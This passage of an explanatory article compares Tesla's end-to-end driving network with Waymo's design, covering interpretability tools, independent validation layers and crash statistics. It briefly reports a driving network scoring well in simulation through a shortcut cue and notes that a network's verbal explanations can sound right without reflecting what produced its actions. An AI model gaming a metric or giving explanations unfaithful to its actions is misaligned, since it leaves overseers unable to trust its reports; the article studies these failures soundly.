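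Networks trained on human drivers' paths often scored above 50 percent. The group fixed this by training on labelled lane centres instead. The drivers had typically strayed about 20 centimetres from the centre, so the distortion, which depended on the driver's position, no longer reliably indicated the correct answer. Scores fell below 5 percent, and the networks drove very well on the road. The group had found the fault by comparing simulation with real driving and then running a controlled experiment, without needing to interpret the network's weights.

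### Structured outputs and concepts

Tesla tries to make its network easier to check by having it output more than driving commands. Elluswamy said in 2025 that engineers can prompt the same network for structured outputs, such as nearby objects, traffic lights, road boundaries or a 3D map of occupied space. They can also prompt it in plain language for an explanation of a decision. If the car drives towards the woman at the kerb, they can request a list of objects and check whether it includes her.

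That only partly restores the division between seeing and planning. Elluswamy said that the driving commands are the only output that matters in the car, and that the others are auxiliary. The commands need not depend on the list of objects. If the woman is on the list, the network had information about her somewhere, but the layers that set the speed may not have used it. An explanation in words has the same weakness, since it can sound right without describing what produced the action. Elluswamy said that the network can also reason in words before acting, but that this would take too long for every decision. Reasoning first might tie the explanation more closely to the action.

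Engineers can use Tesla's learned simulator to run controlled experiments like the one that showed PilotNet relied on a shortcut. In one of Elluswamy's examples, engineers changed a recorded scene so that another vehicle cut across the Tesla's path, while the rest of the traffic moved as before. Any change in the Tesla's driving must come from that vehicle or from a flaw in the generated video. Elluswamy showed videos but gave no measurements of how closely the simulator matches real roads.

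The self-driving company Motional and MIT have tried to make the explanation part of the decision. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) inserted a module called CW-Net into the middle of a neural-network planner. The module estimates from the planner's internal signals whether concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist" apply. The last part of the planner must use those concepts to choose a path, so the car acts on the same concepts it displays. *Nature* published the work in September 2026.

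The researchers tested CW-Net in a Motional car with a safety driver. The car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. According to Tomov's *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026), CW-Net's display showed that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle that did not exist. In another test, the car always stopped for a cyclist, and the driver assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist. The perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner ignored the detection and a backup safety system applied the brakes. Someone who only watched the car would have counted each stop as a success. After learning that the backup system was doing the braking, the driver took more care around the cyclist.

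The explanations also helped non-experts. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that participants in online studies that used scenes from Las Vegas predicted the car's behaviour significantly better with CW-Net. According to Tomov, adding the module changed driving performance by less than 1 percent.

According to MIT News, the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled scenes, which lets it identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings. A concept on the display can still be false, as with the imaginary vehicle. Even then, it faithfully explains the car's behaviour, because the planner acts on it, but a driver cannot rely on it to describe the road accurately.

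The method was easier to apply to Motional's planner than it would be to Tesla's network. Motional's planner received its information from a separate perception system, so the researchers could confirm from that system's output that the car had detected the cyclist. A network that runs from pixels to steering has no separate perception output to check.

### Waymo's design

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now runs taxis with no human driver. It once used many specialised models, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for noticing when a light turned green, but gradually moved to fewer, larger ones. In December 2025, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* described a design that the company distinguishes from both modular and pure end-to-end approaches.

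The design has a fast component and a slow one. The fast one, a sensor fusion encoder, combines input from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The slow one, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire but the lane past it is clear, this model can signal that the car should turn round or take another route. A third component, the world decoder, uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to produce the car's trajectory.

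These components pass each other embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning is learned in training rather than defined by engineers. During training, errors in the decoder's output pass back through the whole system and adjust what the other two components send. If the angle of a pedestrian's head helps predict whether she will cross, the encoder can learn to include it even if no engineer thought of it. This addresses Elluswamy's complaint that fixed interfaces lose information.

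Waymo's model also produces structured outputs, including objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. Engineers can compare the list of objects with a recording to see whether the encoder detected everyone. While driving, the car also uses structured outputs to help check whether a proposed path is safe, and a separate validation layer must verify each path. Even so, perception and planning are less cleanly separated than in a traditional modular stack. The decoder receives embeddings as well as objects, so it could ignore a pedestrian who is on the list or react to something that isn't.

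Waymo also explored a design closer to Tesla's with EMMA, a research prototype from 2024. EMMA was a single model, built on Gemini, that turned camera images directly into a trajectory, objects and road layout. Its developers reported poor spatial reasoning and heavy computing requirements, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told the newsletter that such a design makes it very easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. The vision-language model in Waymo's current cars resembles EMMA, but the sensor fusion encoder beside it supplies the speed and spatial accuracy that EMMA lacked.

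### Waymo's case against a single network

In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* warned that networks which turn raw pixels directly into steering commands risk "black box failures", because it is hard to understand how they make decisions. Waymo's system has a validation layer, which itself uses AI, that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and blocks any that risks a collision. Waymo called this layer "non-negotiable" for driving without a human.

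In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety requirements at the scale on which it operates. Waymo published no test results to support this. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants would favour a company with Waymo's long head start.

Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, reads several of the lessons as a rebuke to Tesla, which Waymo never names. Elluswamy had already made Tesla's opposing case in October 2025, when he contrasted its single network with the modular, sensor-heavy systems of most competitors and listed scalability among its advantages, Teslarati reported. He said in his talk that the approach carries over to different vehicles, places and weather. In January 2026 he added that self-driving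 "is not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem", according to New India Abroad's *Online fury at Tesla VP Elluswamy's need AI not sensors claim*. Cameras are also cheaper than lidar, and Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* argues that if cameras prove sufficient, Tesla could build its robotaxis for a fraction of what Waymo's cost.

Tesla uses "scale" to mean the cost and effort of adding cars and cities, while Waymo uses it to mean the number of miles over which a rare failure can occur. If a network makes a dangerous mistake once in a million miles, most owners will never see it. A driverless fleet that covers three million miles a week would make that mistake about three times a week, with nobody at the wheel to step in.

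Timothy B. Lee argues in the Understanding AI article that Waymo's and Tesla's systems have grown alike and that both companies exaggerate the differences. He cites Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, who points out that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, so a system can have modules and still be trained end-to-end. Lee writes that if Waymo deleted its sensor fusion encoder, the rest would look very similar to Tesla's network. He also suspects that Tesla plays down how modular its own system is.

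Lee is right about the training, and the popular idea that Waymo relies on hand-written rules is out of date. But deleting the encoder would be a bigger change than Lee suggests. The encoder brings in the lidar and radar data and identifies objects, so without it Waymo's engineers would lose much of what they can check. Lee's suspicion about Tesla is plausible, but Tesla has published too little for outsiders to test it.

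The two systems still use different inputs. Tesla's drives without lidar, radar or high-definition maps, while Waymo's uses all three and treats the map as a kind of memory, which helps when visibility is poor. The companies also train on different driving data. Waymo once trained mainly on human driving but now has far more data from cars driving with no human responsible, while Tesla depends heavily on data from its customers' cars. Waymo argues that human supervision can smooth over situations that a driverless car has to handle alone.

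The validation layer is the most important difference for anyone worried about a network that nobody fully understands. Elluswamy described no equivalent in his 2025 talk. A separate layer can block a bad path even if engineers cannot explain why the network proposed it, much as Motional's backup system stopped for the cyclist. The amount of protection depends on the information the layer receives. If it relied only on the main model's list of objects, it would miss any pedestrian absent from that list. Waymo calls the layer independent, but does not specify in its two accounts which sensor data the layer uses or how often it rejects a path.

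## What do the crash records of Tesla and Waymo show?

Tesla has two crash records, one for owners using FSD and one for its robotaxis, and Waymo has one for its taxis, which have no human driver. The three records differ in who is responsible for the driving. Tesla owners who use FSD must supervise it and remain responsible throughout. Tesla's robotaxis began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the car, and some have driven without one since January 2026.

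A crash rate for supervised FSD measures the driver and the software together. Suppose the software on its own would crash once in 50,000 miles, and an alert driver prevents 99 of every 100 of those crashes. Together they crash once in 5 million miles. Software that crashes a tenth as often, paired with an inattentive driver who prevents only 90 of every 100 crashes, has the same combined rate. The rate alone therefore can't show how safe either car would be without a driver. In its own filing for European approval, Tesla lists "the driver's ability to take over control" among the reasons for its low collision rates.

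### FSD supervised by owners

According to Electrek, Tesla's safety page reported in 2026 one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD switched on, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver, an eightfold difference. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* also gives Tesla's figures for its cars when people drive them manually.

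| Driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla with supervised FSD | 5.3 million |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 2.2 million |
| Tesla driven manually, without them | 855,000 |
| US average, as Tesla estimates it | 660,000 |

A manually driven Tesla with active safety features goes 3.3 times as far between major collisions as the average US vehicle. A Tesla with FSD on goes 2.4 times as far as that manually driven Tesla, which is the more relevant comparison for judging the software.

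Tesla also counted crashes differently for the US average than for its own cars. For the average, it divided the miles driven by all US vehicles by the estimated number of vehicles in crashes where a tow truck removed at least one passenger car. For its own cars, it counted crashes that set off an airbag, and many crashes that require a tow truck are less severe than that. For an investigation republished by Carrier Management (2026), Reuters asked the former NHTSA statistician Marco Benedetti to redo the comparison using airbag crashes on both sides. Tesla claimed at the time that its cars went ten times as far between crashes with FSD or the simpler Autopilot system on, but Benedetti's comparison reduced this to about three times. If the same correction applies to the current figures, the eightfold difference falls to between twofold and threefold.

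Tesla defends its choice by pointing out that most crashes in the main alternative, a database of all police-reported crashes, caused only property damage. But the towed-crash data also includes airbag deployments, so Tesla could have matched the two counts.

Reuters raised other objections. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 years for the average US vehicle, and newer cars of every make have better safety equipment. Tesla also counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on at impact or within the five seconds before, whereas federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. If a driver grabs the wheel to escape a bad manoeuvre and hits something seven seconds later, Tesla counts that as manual driving. A letter to NHTSA published by Senator Markey's office (2026) adds that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends Tesla the data.

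Owners also choose where to use FSD, and most of its miles are on highways, where crashes are rarer per mile. To account for this, Tesla compares FSD with manually driven Teslas on the same class of road. It reports that in North America in 2025, major collisions were 69 percent less frequent with FSD on arterial roads, 50 percent on urban collector roads and 40 percent on local streets, compared with manual driving with active safety features. Since both groups are Teslas with the same recording equipment, this comparison also largely removes differences in car age and crash definitions.

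Comparing crashes within a class of road doesn't account for owners' choices about when to use FSD on those roads. Tesla acknowledges that it could not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that its results are not causal estimates. When owners switch FSD off in a snowstorm or before a confusing junction, some of the hardest miles are counted as manual driving.

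Tesla's European figures make it possible to work out how much the road mix matters. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard*, reports 12 crashes in 102 million kilometres with FSD, against 627 in 1,296 million kilometres driven manually with active safety features, which makes crashes 4.1 times less frequent with FSD. But 64 percent of the FSD distance was on highways, compared with 45 percent of the manual distance. At the manual crash rates for each type of road, the FSD distance would have produced about 40 crashes:

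65.5 × (137 / 578.1) + 36.6 × (490 / 717.6) ≈ 40.5

Here 65.5 and 36.6 are the millions of kilometres that FSD covered on highways and on other roads, and the fractions are crashes per million kilometres of manual driving. Dividing 40.5 by 12 gives 3.4, so most of FSD's advantage remains after adjusting for the road mix. Because twelve crashes is a small sample, random variation alone would allow a true ratio anywhere from about two to six and a half.

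Together, the figures make it plausible that an attentive owner with FSD crashes less than the same owner without it. They are much weaker evidence of how safe FSD is on its own. Volunteers reported a safety-related takeover about every 1,950 miles with version 14. If one in 300 of those takeovers prevented a major collision, the software alone would have a major collision about every 585,000 miles, which is worse than Tesla's figure for the average US driver.

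### Two federal inquiries into FSD

NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2024 after four crashes in which FSD was on and visibility was poor. By March 2026 it had identified nine, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) explains that Tesla's software is supposed to detect when the cameras can no longer see well and warn the driver. In the crashes investigators reviewed, it failed to detect common causes of poor visibility, such as glare, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's replies revealed more crashes in which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

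Tesla has since updated the warning software, but by its own analysis the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting. The agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, in which it gathers evidence for a possible recall. The inquiry covers 3.2 million cars, according to Electrek.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, before version 12 reached customers, so the car was almost certainly running the older software, which made most decisions using rules. The death is therefore not evidence against Tesla's end-to-end network.

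In October 2025 NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into traffic violations, covering 2.88 million cars. Reuters (2025) reported that the agency had 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In some of the reports, cars using FSD had driven through red lights or against the direction of traffic during a lane change. Both inquiries were still active in May 2026, and NHTSA does not appear to have closed either or announced a recall since.

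Deaths are especially hard to attribute to FSD. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) identified fatal crashes for which Tesla had told NHTSA that Autopilot or FSD was on. Autopilot is a different product, so these crashes cannot simply be added to FSD's record. According to the letter from Senator Markey's office, Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts details of such crashes.

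### Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo's cars have no driver to catch mistakes, so their crash rate is a more direct measure of the system. The main independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024.

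Human crash statistics come from police reports, which leave out most minor crashes, but self-driving companies had to report even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. The researchers therefore read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They automatically counted any crash in which an airbag deployed. If someone complained of pain but left the scene, the researchers judged a police report unlikely.

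IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts 736 crashes on public roads across all companies, after removing duplicates and cases where the automation was off, and classifies 22 percent of them as likely to be reported to the police. Of that 22 percent, 64 crashes involved Waymo cars with no driver, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68 percent below the 4.06 that Smart Cities Dive reports for human drivers. Crashes with injuries were 81 percent less frequent.

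The researchers may have made mistakes in sorting the crashes by hand, but it would take many to close the gap. If they had wrongly dismissed as many driverless Waymo crashes as they counted, Waymo's rate would rise to 2.56, still 37 percent below the human rate. The human rate is also probably an underestimate, because many drivers don't report crashes they should.

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did, and that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40 percent less often. This does not suggest that cautious robotaxis get hit more because they brake unexpectedly.

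The results varied between cities. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, on a small sample. The objection about newer cars also applies, since Waymo's vehicles are modern and the human figure covers cars of all ages. The study ends in 2024, so it does not cover most of the cities Waymo has entered since.

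The Drive argued that the study's main lesson was the limitations of its data. IIHS itself considers federal reporting inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteered its driverless mileage. The researchers found 50 crashes of police-reportable severity involving Cruise, a rival robotaxi company, but couldn't calculate its crash rate. Reading every crash description by hand will also become impractical as fleets grow.

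Waymo's own latest figures also show fewer crashes than it estimates human drivers would have had: 82 percent fewer with injuries (841 fewer) and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or deaths (55 fewer). The second reduction implies that Waymo expected about 58 such crashes and had about three. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent. The figure for all injuries is much more precise because it is based on about 185 crashes. Waymo adjusts its estimate for human drivers to match the kinds of roads and neighbourhoods where its taxis drive, and publishes its methods in peer-reviewed journals.

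Crash rates miss some of Waymo's most serious failures. Five of its cars blocked first responders during a shooting in Texas, according to an April 2026 news report cited by Senator Markey's office. Waymo's software recalls include one in May 2025, after cars hit gates and chains, and another in December 2025, after cars drove past stopped school buses. Illegally passing a school bus endangers the children getting off, but it doesn't add to the crash rate if the car hits nobody.

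### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's robotaxi record is much smaller. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical newsletter article based on NHTSA's data, counts 43 crashes from July 2025 to September 2026, 19 with a safety monitor in the car and 24 without one. The driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles, so they had about 12 reported crashes per million miles.

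That number isn't comparable to the 4.06 for human drivers, because it includes events that few people would report to the police. For example, a robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and a passenger later said they had sought medical care. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* lists this as a collision with a minor injury and hospitalisation. If 22 percent of Tesla's driverless crashes were serious enough for a police report, as in the IIHS study, the rate would be about 2.6 per million miles. The true share is probably higher than 22 percent, because NHTSA dropped the most trivial incidents from its reporting rules in 2025. At 50 percent, the rate would be 6. So the public data doesn't settle whether Tesla's driverless cars crash more or less often than people.

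Critics have sometimes ignored this difference in definitions. Fortune (2026) compared an early count of 14 robotaxi crashes, or one per 57,000 miles, with Tesla's estimate that the average driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles. Tesla derives that estimate partly from the ratio of minor to major collisions among its manually driven cars, so it does not cover the same events as the reports to NHTSA.

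On Tesla's earnings call in July 2026, its head of AI said that the robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Tesla did not define "notable", but the term must exclude at least some reported crashes, because Motorhead counted three crashes a month involving the driverless cars from May to July.

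Even zero police-reportable crashes would prove little over that distance. If crashes occur at random at a rate of r per million miles, the chance of none in 0.38 million miles is e^(−0.38r). The highest rate compatible with zero crashes at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

r = ln(20) / 0.38 ≈ 7.9 crashes per million miles

This is nearly twice the human rate of 4.06. Drivers with that rate would have about a 21 percent chance of covering 380,000 miles without a crash. Tesla would need about 740,000 crash-free miles to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was lower. If "notable" refers only to severe crashes, which are much rarer among human drivers, Tesla would need far more miles.

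The reported mileage suggests that driverless crashes rose more slowly than miles driven, although Motorhead argues the opposite, citing nine crashes in August and six in September. If the cars had driven about 380,000 miles by the July call and nearly 2 million by the end of September, they covered about four times as far in those ten weeks as in all the months before. Crashes rose much less, from nine in May through July to 15 in August and September. Either the crash rate fell or the two mileage figures measure different things.

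Motorhead found five of these crashes in which a remote operator had taken control, three of them since the cars went driverless. In July 2025, an operator drove a robotaxi up a kerb and into a metal fence, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In four of the five cases, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself, which is also a failure, even though the network was not steering when the car crashed. Motorhead found no remote driving in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company.

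Tesla's newest robotaxi, the two-seat Cybercab, entered commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. Its driverless version has no steering wheel or pedals. By mid-November, NHTSA's data included eight Cybercab crashes, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four involved driverless cars, and the other four involved versions with manual controls and a human supervisor. Many of the crashes happened at very low speed.

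NHTSA is also deciding whether to investigate a petitioner's allegation, submitted with three videos, that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted speed limits in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records that the agency opened the petition on 9 October and that it covers about 1,000 vehicles and involves no crashes.

### Separating the network from everything else

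Waymo has the strongest evidence of safe driverless operation, but that doesn't show that its design is better than a single end-to-end network. For example, in the poor-visibility crashes, a car with radar or lidar might have detected the vehicle ahead through the glare, even if one network made all the decisions. A modular stack that relied on the same cameras might still have hit it.

Where the cars drive also matters. Waymo chooses its cities and maps them in advance, while Tesla owners can use FSD on almost any road. Tesla's robotaxis are closer to Waymo's in this respect. According to Carrier Management, former employees told Reuters that Tesla filmed the Austin service area for months before the launch and had workers label its traffic lights and road signs. A good record in Austin would partly reflect that preparation and would not show how the same network drives in an unfamiliar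 town.

The three records also differ in how humans can help. An owner can correct FSD within a second, a remote operator can drive a stuck Tesla robotaxi, and Waymo's cars have to handle an emergency themselves. None of the three records comes from a purely modular system, since Waymo also trains its main components together.

In principle, the best comparison is between versions 11 and 12 of FSD, which ran on the same cars, with the same cameras and supervising owners. If Tesla published each version's crash rates on city streets, broken down by road class, most of these differences would disappear. Tesla has published only combined figures, and its redactions prevent outsiders from breaking them down.
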